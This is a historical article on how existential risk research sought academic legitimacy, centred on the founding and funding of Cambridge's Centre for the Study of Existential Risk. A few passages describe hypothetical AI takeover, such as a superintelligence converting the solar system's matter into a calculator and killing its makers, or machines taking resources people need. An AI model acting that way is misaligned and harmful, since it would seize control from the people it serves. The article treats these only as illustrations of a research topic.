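# How existential risk research sought academic standing at Cambridge and MIT in the 2010s

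## What is existential risk research, and how was it regarded before 2012?

Existential risk research is the academic study of how humanity could die out or lose its future for good. Researchers treat dangers such as nuclear war, engineered diseases, asteroid impacts and artificial intelligence (AI) as one group, whatever their cause. The field barely had a name in 2002. In 2012 it gained a base at the University of Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and in 2014 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an independent non-profit, started up at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Many academics still thought the subject disreputable, and the founders of both bodies hoped that eminent supporters would help to change that.

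### Existential and global catastrophic risk

The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk, which can be personal, local or global. Intensity is how badly each member of the group would fare. People can recover from an endurable risk or learn to cope with it, while a terminal risk kills them or permanently cripples their prospects. This gives six categories. Car theft is personal and endurable, and a fatal car crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are the sixth category, global and terminal. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that, if things went badly, would wipe out the intelligent life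 that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

The words about potential in Bostrom's definition make the term much broader. A world dictatorship that never ended could count as an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody. CSER's website once used a narrower wording, a threat to "the existence of our entire species", which would exclude such a dictatorship. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* compares this wording with Bostrom's. It comes from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), which publishes the journal that carried Bostrom's paper.

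A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. Existential risks are the most extreme of these. Sundaram and Mani (2025) explain in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* that the threshold for a global catastrophe is a matter of convention. Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković suggested 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss. A later report for the Global Challenges Foundation used a tenth of the world's population, and another group of researchers has since proposed a quarter. The choice affects which disasters count. Covid-19 passes the 10 million threshold if the higher estimates of its death toll, up to 20 million, are right, but it killed far less than a tenth of humanity. The influenza of 1918 also falls short of a tenth, since it killed 5.4% of the world's population on the highest estimate.

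Sundaram and Mani count the Black Death of the fourteenth century as a global catastrophe, and humanity recovered from it. As an example of an existential catastrophe, from which humanity could not recover, Bostrom imagined a machine far more intelligent than any person. Its makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing them in the process. He classed a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan and a conventional world war as recoverable, but stressed that "endurable" did not mean acceptable.

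### What existed before the Cambridge centre

Scientists had been warning of human extinction for half a century before anyone proposed a field to study it. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, trace the tradition to physicists of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Some of them founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and the first Doomsday Clock appeared on its cover two years later. In a 1955 manifesto, Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences on science and world affairs, which shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who had helped Russell start them. These warnings did not damage the standing of those involved, at least as a group. The weapon they warned about plainly existed, and several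 of them had helped to build it.

In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, the fullest history of the field, Beard and Torres (2024) date its beginning as a unified subject to Bostrom's 2002 paper. Earlier authors had mostly studied one hazard at a time, though the philosopher John Leslie had written a general book on human extinction in 1996. Bostrom considered the hazards together, asked how they compared, and counted the loss of humanity's future as well as the deaths.

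Public attention came the next year, 2003, when Martin Rees, a well-known cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, published *Our Final Century*. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, Rees (2003) conceded that a cosmologist's viewpoint might seem "incongruous" for practical problems on Earth. In the book, he surveyed the harm that error or terrorism could do with nuclear, biological and other technologies, and put the odds that our present civilisation would survive to the end of the century at "no better than 50-50". Tickell, reviewing the book in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, quoted the estimate and doubted it, having more faith in human ingenuity.

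Readers easily mistook Rees's figure for the odds of human extinction. He was writing about the survival of present civilisation, which could fall without the species dying out, but the edition that Tickell reviewed had the subtitle *The 50-50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*. Beard and Torres think the estimate "of little scientific or academic value" but credit it with drawing both the public and scholars to the subject. That verdict seems fair, since no model or body of data stood behind the number and it carried weight largely because Rees gave it. The philosopher A. C. Grayling made much the same point as praise in his review, *Apocalypse Now*, which told readers that the book's provenance mattered because it was the work of a distinguished scientist and not "another futurological diatribe". Nine years before the Cambridge centre opened, Grayling was already using an author's reputation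 to distinguish serious writing on human survival from the rest.

Few institutions studied existential risk before 2012. Bostrom, who had been at Yale when his paper appeared, founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) within Oxford's philosophy department in 2005. FHI, which closed in 2024, was the first university institute dedicated to the subject.

An older organisation had grown up in California, outside the universities. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence took its name from the "singularity", a supposed point at which machines overtake human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, dates the institute to 2000. Beard and Torres give 2005, but that must be a slip, since their own notes cite a work the institute published in 2001. Its author was Eliezer Yudkowsky,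 a founder of the institute, who aimed to develop "friendly AI", a machine with at least human-level intelligence and goals that would not harm people. From 2006 the institute hosted a yearly Singularity Summit, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel had helped to start. In 2012 Singularity University, a separate venture of Kurzweil's, took over the summit and the Singularity name, and the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

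### Three waves of research

Beard and Torres divide the field's history into three waves, each with its own values and methods.

The transhumanist wave began with Bostrom's paper. Transhumanists believe people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Researchers in this wave combined that belief with a form of utilitarianism which holds that a larger population of happy beings makes a better world. Since the future might contain astronomical numbers of such beings, they thought anything that prevented that future would be an incomparable loss. Their methods were more conventional. They listed possible causes of disaster, traced how each could lead to catastrophe, and looked for a point where the process could be stopped.

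The effective altruist wave grew after 2009, when the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord helped found Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Its members began with global poverty, but many later adopted longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. They compared causes by how important, neglected and tractable each one was, and they multiplied the value of an outcome by its probability. By this calculation, if the future may be vast, even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction is worth more than almost any good one can do today. Supporters took this as a reason to work on preventing extinction. Beard and Torres note that critics can instead treat the conclusion as proof that the premises are flawed.

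In the systems-oriented wave, researchers from disaster studies, the earth sciences and public policy shifted their focus from single causes of disaster to the weaknesses of the societies affected. Whether a hazard such as a volcanic eruption becomes a global catastrophe also depends on how much the world's food supply relies on sunlight and stable trade, and on whether governments have prepared. The risk scholar Seth Baum and the earth-system modeller Itsuki Handoh published an early example of this work in 2014, and a team at CSER published a fuller scheme in 2018. Most of these researchers are not committed to maximising future value, and some oppose that goal.

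Beard and Torres place themselves "squarely" in the systems-oriented wave and thank CSER's reading group for comments, so they had an interest in presenting the earlier work as narrow and their own as the remedy. They do say that the waves overlap, that none has replaced another and that many scholars have moved between them. Even colleagues divide the waves differently. Sundaram and Mani, who work at CSER and follow the same history, put Bostrom's papers in the second wave. Still, the rough order is useful for the years before 2012, because the systems-oriented work had hardly begun by then and effective altruism was new. An academic looking for existential risk research in 2010 would have found mainly the transhumanist kind.

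### Why many academics doubted it

Transhumanism was built into Bostrom's theory of existential risk. He sorted existential catastrophes into four classes, and only one of them, the "bang", is sudden extinction. In a "crunch", human life continues but humanity never develops into "posthumanity". Some crunches would look like ordinary history to a reader with no wish for posthuman descendants, yet Bostrom counted them as existential catastrophes, along with extinction. The paper was peer-reviewed, but it appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which later also published Bostrom's history of transhumanist thought. Even Rees used some of the vocabulary; *Scientists*, a South China Morning Post column on his book, quotes him on life's "human and post-human future". Beard and Torres expect that most people, including academics, would find a field with such goals "absurd" because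 they do not share them. They add that this does not settle whether the field's claims are true.

The subject also overlapped with science fiction. Novelists had described the death of the last human being and the rise of machines long before scholars took up either theme, and Beard and Bronson credit the first book-length factual survey of such catastrophes to Isaac Asimov, better known for his novels. Bostrom's list did little to separate the subject from fiction. He ranked the possible "bangs" roughly by probability, as a basis for discussion. He put the misuse of self-replicating robots the size of bacteria first, nuclear war second, and third, ahead of engineered viruses, the possibility that we are living in a computer simulation that someone will shut down. Bostrom granted that some readers would think the simulation entry frivolous, but replied that it would be dishonest to leave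 it out until somebody had refuted the argument for it.

The lack of evidence was a harder problem, because it would have remained even if everyone had shared the field's values. Humanity has never gone extinct, so researchers have no record from which to estimate a frequency, and they cannot learn by trial and error from an event that leaves no survivors. Bostrom relied on subjective probability. He thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%, and argued that even a 1% chance would justify serious study, given the stakes. The second claim is much easier to defend because it needs only a modest probability, but it does not show what research would produce a better estimate.

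Some early researchers tried to make up for the lack of data by reasoning alone. In the "doomsday argument", which Leslie defended at length, you treat yourself as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. Between 60 and 100 billion have been born so far. Suppose the final total will be either 200 billion or 100 trillion. Your chance of holding any particular place in the birth order is one in 200 billion in the first case and one in 100 trillion in the second, so your actual place is 500 times likelier if the total is small. You should therefore multiply your previous odds of an early end by 500. Beard and Torres report that researchers in the field widely accept arguments of this kind and that outsiders are generally sceptical. An outsider might doubt that one's place in the birth order can justify so large a change in the odds.

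The subject also did not belong to any discipline. Bostrom called it unavoidably speculative and interdisciplinary, and thought this partly explained why scholars had neglected it. An astronomer can judge a paper on asteroids and a virologist one on smallpox, but no established group of referees could judge a paper comparing those risks with the risk from a hostile machine. Even in 2025, Sundaram and Mani found few if any journals devoted to the field, and noted that much of its work circulated in reports, online forums and shared documents. Working in such an area is a considerable risk for a young researcher. Huw Price, the Cambridge philosopher who helped to found CSER, later used the term "reputation trap" for a subject in this position.

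### Legitimacy, and in whose eyes

Legitimacy here means that a given audience accepts a subject as a proper one to study, fund or act on, not that the subject's claims are true. One audience may accept a subject that another does not, and before 2012 four audiences regarded existential risk research quite differently.

Most academics ignored the field. Bostrom complained in 2002 that the life of the dung fly had received more scholarly attention. By Sundaram and Mani's count, which they call crude, the number of publications using the field's terms began to rise steeply only around 2010. Beard and Torres, writing in about 2020, remember when people saw the subject as "crazy and outlandish". They date the change to the previous five years, which would mean that the old attitude lasted for some years after the Cambridge centre opened.

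AI researchers were a smaller audience, but their opinions were especially relevant because one of the main alleged dangers came from their own work. In 2008 the president of their American association, the AAAI, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. According to Pueyo, its members seem to have assumed that machines would eventually reach human-level intelligence. They were more sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine repeatedly improves itself until it far surpasses people, though some panellists recommended more research on the idea.

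Governments dealt with the hazards one at a time. A treaty banning biological weapons had been in force since 1975, and NASA ran a programme to track asteroids that might come near the Earth. Officials didn't need the concept of existential risk to do this work, and taking these hazards seriously did not lead them to take seriously those that had no treaty or agency.

The public was the easiest audience to reach. National newspapers reviewed Rees's book. Turney's review, *Our Final Century by Martin Rees* (2003), appeared in *The Independent* above the line "How a bored teenager could destroy the planet". Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* became a bestseller in 2005. But people could enjoy either book without thinking that universities should employ researchers to study its theme.

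## How was the Cambridge centre founded?

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) took about four years to grow from a conversation into a working research centre. Two of its three founders first talked about the danger from AI in the summer of 2011. In November 2012 British and American news outlets reported on the planned centre, although it had no staff, premises or long-term funding. According to CSER's history, its first postdoctoral researchers (academics on short contracts after a doctorate) started in September 2015. The plan and the name date from 2012, but for most of the next three years the centre consisted of its founders, a manager on loan from Oxford and a list of advisers.

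### A taxi ride and a dinner

Jaan Tallinn is a software engineer who helped create Skype. In the summer of 2011 he shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Huw Price, who was about to take up the Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy at Cambridge. When Price asked what he was working on, Tallinn said that he spent much of his time trying to improve humanity's odds, and that he thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. Price (2013) wrote in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* that he already knew of the idea that AI might be dangerous, but had never met anyone who found it so pressing, let alone someone with Tallinn's record in software.

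The University of Cambridge gave a slightly different version of Tallinn's remark when it publicised the centre, in which he put AI above both diseases only "in his pessimistic moments". In both versions he was describing a feeling, and Price did not adopt the estimate. Price wrote that he had not yet seen a strong case for being quite so pessimistic, but that he also saw no compelling reason to think humanity would come through the arrival of smarter machines in reasonable shape. Tallinn's background and commitment seem to have drawn Price in more than any particular argument.

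Price already knew Martin Rees, then Master of Trinity College, who had been warning about new technology for a decade and worried most about biotechnology. Price thought he could be "a kind of catalyst between these two activists, and their respective circles", so he took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity and introduced him to Rees. Tallinn had money, some of which went to MIRI and FHI, and knew the people who already worried about AI. Rees was one of Britain's best-known scientists and had been president of the Royal Society, the national academy of science.

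Price (2022) recalls in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* that the plan for a centre came out of conversations among the three men and others in the spring of 2012. In one of them, Price remarked that some of the issues they wanted to study seemed "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said that this was why the project was important. From then on, they meant the centre to be what Price calls a "reputational counterweight", which would use the good name of Cambridge and of its supporters to make neglected risks more respectable. Price wrote this ten years later, but he had used the same word in November 2012, when he told the Associated Press that people tended to regard the danger from AI as a "flakey concern" (Hui, 2012, *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*).

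Readers of LessWrong, a web forum where many people worried about AI, learned of the plan from a notice in April 2012. A later discussion on the forum, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), reproduces the notice. Its author approved of the people involved but thought the centre's output would depend "hugely on who they pick to run the thing".

By June the founders had a provisional name and a public statement, which the Kurzweil Library published as *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2012). The statement listed AI, biotechnology and artificial life, nanotechnology and extreme climate change as possible sources of danger. The founders said they were preparing a prospectus for a research centre within the university and would welcome offers of support. They already had eight advisers. Three were at Cambridge: the philosopher Tim Crane,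 the statistician David Spiegelhalter, who held a chair in the public understanding of risk, and David Cleevely, the founding director of the university's Centre for Science and Policy. The other five were Nick Bostrom of FHI, the philosopher David Chalmers, the Harvard geneticist George Church, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Jonathan Wiener, a professor of law and public policy at Duke University. None of the eight held a post in computer science, though AI came first on the founders' list.

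Price defined the centre's subject more narrowly than Bostrom had. By existential risks, he wrote, the founders meant roughly "catastrophic risks to our species that are 'our fault'", because they arise from human technology. This left out asteroids and volcanoes, which Price thought better studied and probably less dangerous. It also left out Bostrom's "crunches", in which humanity survives but can never become posthuman, so a Cambridge professor could support the centre without taking a view on posthumanity.

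### The publicity of November 2012

The University of Cambridge publicised the proposal in late November 2012. Its press release began with I. J. Good, a Cambridge-trained mathematician and wartime codebreaker who had worked with Alan Turing. Good had written about an intelligence explosion in 1965, and thought the "ultra-intelligent machine" that caused it would be the last invention people needed to make. The release also named biotechnology, nanotechnology and climate change, but most of it was about AI. In it, Price described a possible "Pandora's box" moment and compared humans facing an ultra-intelligent machine to gorillas, which are dying out because people control their habitat, not because people hate them.

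The university was careful to call the centre "proposed", and Hui reported that it would launch the following year. Much of the press focused on killer robots, though the centre also planned to study engineered diseases and the climate. Google News soon listed 119 sources for the story. One participant in the LessWrong discussion went through 16 of the articles and found that eight carried a picture from the *Terminator* films and eleven mentioned *Terminator* in the text. Only *New Scientist* had no *Terminator* picture and no mention of Arnold Schwarzenegger or HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The 16 were not a random sample, but the count suggests how journalists understood the centre. Rees wrote a piece for *The Guardian* that gave more space to the other risks, though its header also mentioned *Terminator*.

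The founders had sought this attention. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then project manager at FHI, with no official role at the new centre, told the forum that CSER had run a "deliberate and well-orchestrated" media campaign. He explained that CSER had published nothing because, although it had been founded, it had no employees and was still raising seed money. Ó hÉigeartaigh was in touch with the founders and wished them well, so he had no reason to understate their progress.

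In January 2013 Price made his own case for the centre's work on AI in a *New York Times* essay. He argued that human intelligence has its present level and form because of biological accidents, such as the need for a baby's head to fit through the birth canal, and that this intelligence gives us our control over the environment. He also argued that technology will probably let us get past the biological limits, either by altering our own minds or by building machines that can do as much. If all this is right, people could lose the advantage that gives them this control.

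Price knew that critics would attack the third step. Some would say that AI had a poor record, and others that minds differ fundamentally from computers. He replied that it matters only whether a machine can control things better than we can, not whether it thinks as we do. For example, an automated furniture factory might take over resources that people need to live, even if it couldn't do philosophy. He also challenged sceptics to say what level of animal intelligence a machine could reach, such as that of a fish or an early mammal, and what biology did after that point that no machine could ever do.

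This makes it hard to argue that machines could never match people. It doesn't show when they might do so or how likely that is, and Price, who disclaimed any great expertise, offered no estimate of either. He instead borrowed Tallinn's comparison to seat belts, which people wear even though an accident is unlikely. The comparison supports spending a little on research, which was all the founders were asking for. It would support much costlier precautions only if someone first showed that the risk was large.

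Price admitted that the centre's supporters disagreed about which risk was the most urgent. A Cambridge zoologist had told him that he feared designer bacteria and found the risk from AI far-fetched by comparison. Rees's priorities were closer to the zoologist's than to Tallinn's. Because the centre would cover several technologies, its supporters could work together without resolving this disagreement.

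### Finding a host and looking for money

After the announcement, Price approached FHI about applying jointly for academic grants. In January 2013 the two groups sent their first application to the European Research Council, which funds academic research for the European Union. The grant would have funded a large five-year research programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk". Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist known for his work on sustainability and on what we owe to future generations, joined Price, Rees and Bostrom in leading the bid, which got through the first two rounds.

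The bid failed in the last round. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in *Update on establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk* that the reviewers had ranked it very highly, but that it had always been a long shot because the applicants wanted a lot of money for something that was "not a 'traditional' academic discipline". An application to the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a British public funder, also failed that autumn. The explanation is the applicants' own, and good proposals often fail simply because funders have too little money. If the academic reviewers did rank both bids highly, though, they did not think the subject absurd.

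Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the update in the summer of 2013, nine months after the publicity, partly because people kept asking what had happened since. He conceded that the announcement had come before there was a physical centre or any secure long-term funding. By that summer, the university's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) had agreed to host CSER and give it logistical support. The Centre for Science and Policy would help it reach policymakers.

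Tallinn's seed gift paid for a lecture series, workshops, public outreach and the staff time needed to write grant applications. It also bought part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time from FHI, which could use the money to hire part-time cover. He became CSER's acting manager for the next six to twelve months. MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, gave advice and offered to send some of the institute's volunteers. The centre therefore relied at first on Oxford for its manager, and on people already committed to the subject for much of its practical help.

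One reader of the update complained that the organisers ought to give their own money and time before asking others for funds. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied by describing what each organiser was doing. Price and Rees were recruiting advisers, negotiating with the university, meeting funders and policymakers, writing applications and talking to the press. Tallinn had given the seed money, was making introductions and talking to the press, and had been helping to design the website, which Ó hÉigeartaigh thought a poor use of Tallinn's time. The two professors were not rich enough to fund a research centre, and Tallinn was supporting other organisations too. Ó hÉigeartaigh added that a centre with money from respected academic bodies "probably looks more reputable" than one funded mainly by its organisers.

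The LessWrong notice had raised the question of who would run the centre. None of the founders could leave his other work, so much of the routine labour fell to Ó hÉigeartaigh. CRASSH later credited him with taking CSER "from concept to physical centre", securing its funding and recruiting its researchers. The founders supplied the idea, the first money and the contacts, but would have had trouble turning these into a centre without a paid manager.

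### The advisory board

The centre's list of advisers grew faster than the centre itself. By the summer of 2013, Stephen Hawking had joined Spiegelhalter, Church and Chalmers, who were among the original eight. The following year, Whitehead reported 26 supporters in *Cambridge University study centre focuses on risks that could annihilate mankind*, including Dasgupta and the zoologist Robert May. Whitehead called them all scientists, but the board also included philosophers.

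Some advisers did a good deal of work. Dasgupta and Bostrom helped to lead the European bid, and Dasgupta later guided one of the centre's research projects. An adviser could also help simply by agreeing to be listed. Before CSER had appointed any postdoctoral researchers, Whitehead described the calibre of the advisers as "testament to how seriously the issue is being taken". Their involvement suggests that eminent people thought the subject worth studying, but it is little evidence of how large any of the risks were, since most of the advisers worked on something else.

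The founders, Price, Rees and Tallinn, gave CSER's first public lecture on 26 February 2014 in the university's Lady Mitchell Hall. Their subject was how to survive the twenty-first century, and CRASSH (2014) advertised the lecture as free and open to all. Public lectures were much of what the centre could offer until it had money for research.

### The Templeton grant and the first researchers

The money came in 2015, and on 22 March CSER (2015) advertised for up to four postdoctoral researchers to work on "Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk". The centre had three projects ready. Dasgupta would guide one on ethics, Robert Doubleday of the Centre for Science and Policy would guide one on responsible innovation, and the conservation biologist William Sutherland would guide one on "horizon-scanning", methods for spotting new threats early, often by pooling the judgement of many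 experts. Applicants could also propose their own projects.

The breadth of the advertisement puzzled at least one possible applicant. A LessWrong reader, replying to Ó hÉigeartaigh in *Postdoctoral research positions at CSER (Cambridge, UK)*, asked what an economist, a conservation biologist and a man with a doctorate in geography had in common, which journals would publish the work and where the researchers would find jobs afterwards. Unlike an ordinary laboratory, where new researchers have a supervisor in their own field, a new interdisciplinary centre might have nobody qualified to supervise them and no past publications to suggest what the job would be like.

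Price replied through Ó hÉigeartaigh that all three men wanted to apply their expertise to extreme risks from new technology. He did not want to list the relevant disciplines because applicants might think of some that the centre had missed. He expected most of the researchers to publish in the journals of their home fields and make their careers there. This made sense for a young academic who would need a job in two years, and it might spread interest in the subject to other departments. It also meant that CSER would do less to develop journals and referees for existential risk studies, and the field still largely lacked both ten years later. On supervision, Ó hÉigeartaigh said that the centre would pair its staff with outside specialists. He had already designed one such arrangement for a study of cooling the planet with sulphate particles. A climate group in Germany would have supplied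 the missing expertise, but the funder had turned the proposal down.

A much larger grant followed in the autumn. According to the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, the foundation awarded the University of Cambridge $2,744,668 for a project that ran from 1 October 2015 to 30 September 2018, with Price as director. The researchers began with a preliminary model of what studying and managing extreme technological risk would require, which they would refine by putting parts of it into practice. They were to produce scientific papers and practical guidance, and to enlarge the community of scholars, technologists and policymakers who knew about such risks.

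The grant had five subprojects, by Price's count. In October 2015 CSER's *Four new positions at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* (2015) advertised research posts on three of them:

- **Evaluation of extreme technological risk.** The researcher would study whether cost-benefit analysis works for such risks, how to treat small probabilities of very large payoffs, and how to weigh the interests of future generations.
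- **Extreme risk and the culture of science.** The starting point here was a suspicion that scientists' habits suit them badly for finding rare dangers. Scientists tend to ignore far-fetched ideas and let time sort out the few good ones. Price and his colleagues argued in their application that this usually works, but that a long delay could be disastrous if one of the neglected ideas was a correct warning.
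- **Responsible innovation.** The question was how to make the people who develop powerful technologies more aware of risk without discouraging them from innovating, and what earlier attempts to govern technology could teach.

The fourth post was for a project manager. Ó hÉigeartaigh later said that the grant's five postdoctoral researchers also worked on horizon-scanning and on decision theory for AI, which were probably the other two subprojects. Decision theory studies how an agent should choose under uncertainty. It may matter for AI because a machine could face choices for which theories designed for people work badly.

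The advertisements came from two separate projects with similar titles. *Postdoctoral researcher*, a notice on the philosophy recruitment site PhilJobs, describes "Towards a Science" as a two-year project, while the Templeton project ran for three. Shahar Avin, a philosopher of science who had been at Google, was the first of the new researchers to start, in September 2015, a month before the Templeton grant began. Yang Liu, who worked on logic and decision theory, came from Columbia University in October, and Bonnie Wintle, a specialist in forecasting and biosecurity, followed in early 2016.

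Ó hÉigeartaigh (2016), in *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update*, reported that the team had grown from one researcher to eight in the year to August 2016. Catherine Rhodes worked on the governance of biotechnology, Julius Weitzdörfer on disaster law and Adrian Currie on the culture of science. The philosopher S. J. Beard, later a co-author of *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, worked on population ethics. Ó hÉigeartaigh had left FHI to become full-time executive director, and Price divided his time between CSER and the philosophy faculty. They had also begun to spin off a second centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), to focus on AI.

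Ó hÉigeartaigh told the journalist Richard Sergay that Templeton's support had been "absolutely central", because traditional funders did not easily pay for such speculative and interdisciplinary work. The foundation published the interview, so some gratitude was to be expected. But the two failed bids of 2013 support his point about traditional funders, and the five postdoctoral posts funded by Templeton made up more than half of the research team. He said the centre had used the Templeton group as a core and found money elsewhere for specialists in synthetic biology, environmental tipping points and AI policy.

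As CSER hired staff, it defined its subject less strictly. Price told Sergay that it would be a mistake to draw a sharp line between existential risks and less extreme catastrophic ones, because the two raise very similar questions and researchers' interests span both. He still thought it important to point out that only existential risks threaten humanity's entire future. The centre could now hire experts on disaster law or the environment without having to establish that the disasters they studied could cause human extinction.

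### What the university gave

In their June 2012 statement, the founders asked for a small fraction of Cambridge's "great intellectual resources" and of its reputation, and they got some of both. The university let the centre use its name from the start, and its communications office handled the announcement. CRASSH gave CSER an administrative home, and the university could receive a large research grant on the centre's behalf. Dasgupta, Sutherland and Doubleday, whose salaries Cambridge already paid, advised on projects. By 2016 the centre was also working with the university's groups on machine learning, synthetic biology, food security and international law.

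CSER did not have a secure income. The university had agreed to house the centre, but its founders had to find most of the money. Price held a chair that was older than CSER, and the post that PhilJobs advertised was for a fixed term. Most of the centre's grants could not be spent on administrators or fundraisers, so it was short of such staff even as its research team grew. In October 2015 the University of Cambridge (2015) still described CSER as an "initiative" housed in CRASSH. In the summer of 2016 Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that CSER's funding would end in September 2018 unless it won new grants.

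## Why did the founders think a university's reputation could help?

The founders wanted Cambridge's reputation as much as its money or its rooms. They believed some dangers went unstudied because serious scholars were embarrassed to be seen studying them, and that a famous university could reduce that embarrassment. Price explained this reasoning most fully in his 2022 paper on risk and scientific reputation.

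### From "flakey" to respectable

Price argues that researchers have to speculate about catastrophes from new technology because data is scarce, and that most scientists dislike speculation. Price follows Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, who held that scientists normally work within an accepted framework, or paradigm, and press their colleagues to do the same. Anyone who warns of a catastrophe on thin evidence is therefore unwelcome both as a doomsayer and as an eccentric. Other scholars keep away to protect their reputations, so nobody competent checks the warnings, and sound ones are treated the same as silly ones.

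The founders intended Cambridge's name to break this pattern by serving as a "reputational counterweight". Price adds that it would also help to work out which neglected issues needed attention and which could safely stay neglected. On this account, CSER would judge claims as well as promote them. But a subject gains some respectability as soon as a Cambridge centre takes it up, before research has shown whether it deserves any.

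Price was writing a decade later and may have remembered the plan as tidier than it was. But the request for a share of Cambridge's reputation already appears in the statement that The Kurzweil Library published in June 2012, and in almost the same words in the University of Cambridge's undated donor page, *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*. In the university's November 2012 press release, Price called it "an additional danger" if real risks stayed outside serious investigation for "sociological reasons". He wanted Cambridge to give these issues "the prominence and academic respectability that they deserve".

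That last phrase assumes that the issues deserve respect. The founders called for a better understanding of the risks in 2012, but they expressed the idea of sorting good warnings from bad much more clearly in their 2015 application to the Templeton World Charity Foundation. There they wrote that many far-fetched possibilities might prove "of negligible concern", and that researchers had to consider a wide range of them to find the few that mattered.

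Price saw his job as "academic engineering", which meant building a community that could study the risks. In an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, he said it was useful for everyone else to have a "red team" in a place like Cambridge, meaning a group that looks for what might go wrong. He also thought reputation could influence the people who build new technology, because they want the approval of their peers. A community that honoured responsible developers and stigmatised careless ones might make them behave better. Price disliked scientists using stigma against unusual ideas, but he was ready to use it against reckless companies.

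### How a reputation trap works

Price introduced the term "reputation trap" in an essay for the online magazine *Aeon* at the end of 2015. His example was cold fusion, the claim that nuclear reactions like those in the sun can take place near room temperature. Scientists who work on it already have a bad name, so their colleagues discount any evidence they offer, and they can't repair their reputations by arguing. Other scientists avoid the subject for fear of ending up in the same position.

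Price thinks the reasoning that sustains the trap is circular. Physicists rejected cold fusion because most attempts to reproduce it in 1989 failed, so later reports of success ought to interest them. Instead, they ignore those reports because they consider cold fusion pseudoscience, and they consider it pseudoscience because the 1989 attempts failed. Anyone who asks whether the rejection was fair also comes under suspicion, which makes it hard for scientists to notice when they have wrongly rejected a subject.

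Price would keep reputation traps, since far more fringe ideas fail than succeed and the traps save researchers from wasting time on them. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren were ridiculed for claiming that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, and later won a Nobel Prize for showing it. The ridicule presumably delayed better treatment for patients, but science reached the right answer. Price and his colleagues had argued in their grant application that a warning of catastrophe might have to be taken seriously sooner.

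The trap also creates a conflict between a scholar's own interests and everyone else's. A correct warning would benefit the whole world, but a young researcher who takes up a disreputable subject bears the damage to their career alone. Even someone who thinks the subject well worth studying may therefore sensibly leave it to others. A post at Cambridge, with eminent people on the list of advisers, makes taking up the subject less risky. This is a good reason for an institution to step in, even if most of the warnings turn out to be false.

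In April 2017 CSER held a workshop on "Risk and the Culture of Science" at Trinity College with a University College Dublin project on disagreement among experts. The guests included leading philosophers of science and several researchers whom the organisers called "mavericks". These researchers described working on controversial subjects, including geoengineering, cold fusion and the risks of nanotechnology and AI. The organisers asked whether science should make special efforts to protect such people, and whether someone could design a "Maverick Room" for them.

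Price later recommended that scientists understand how reputation sways their judgement and remember that people closer to the evidence may know something they don't. He also wanted to discourage words such as "crank" and "pseudoscience", which he considers insults as much as descriptions. Mavericks would get a politer hearing if scientists took this advice, but it gives very little help in telling useful mavericks from useless ones, and Price himself says the useless ones are much more numerous.

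### What a wrong dismissal costs

The philosophers at the workshop included Heather Douglas, whose work had helped to inspire CSER's project on the culture of science. Douglas argues that scientists should consider the consequences of being wrong, as other people have to. Emergency room doctors accept many false positives, treating people for heart attacks they turn out not to be having, because a false negative, a missed heart attack, could be fatal. Criminal courts accept more false negatives, letting some guilty people go, because convicting the innocent is worse.

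Price applies this to warnings of catastrophe. People may lose everything if they dismiss a danger that proves real, but only some time and money if they study one that proves imaginary. He concludes that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously.

Suppose, for illustration, that a study costs £1 million and, if the risk is real, has a 10% chance of averting a £1 billion loss. The study is then worth £100 million if the risk is real and nothing if it isn't, so its expected benefit exceeds its cost whenever the probability that the risk is real is above 1%. Someone who is 95% sure that the risk is imaginary should still pay for the study, because its expected benefit is £5 million.

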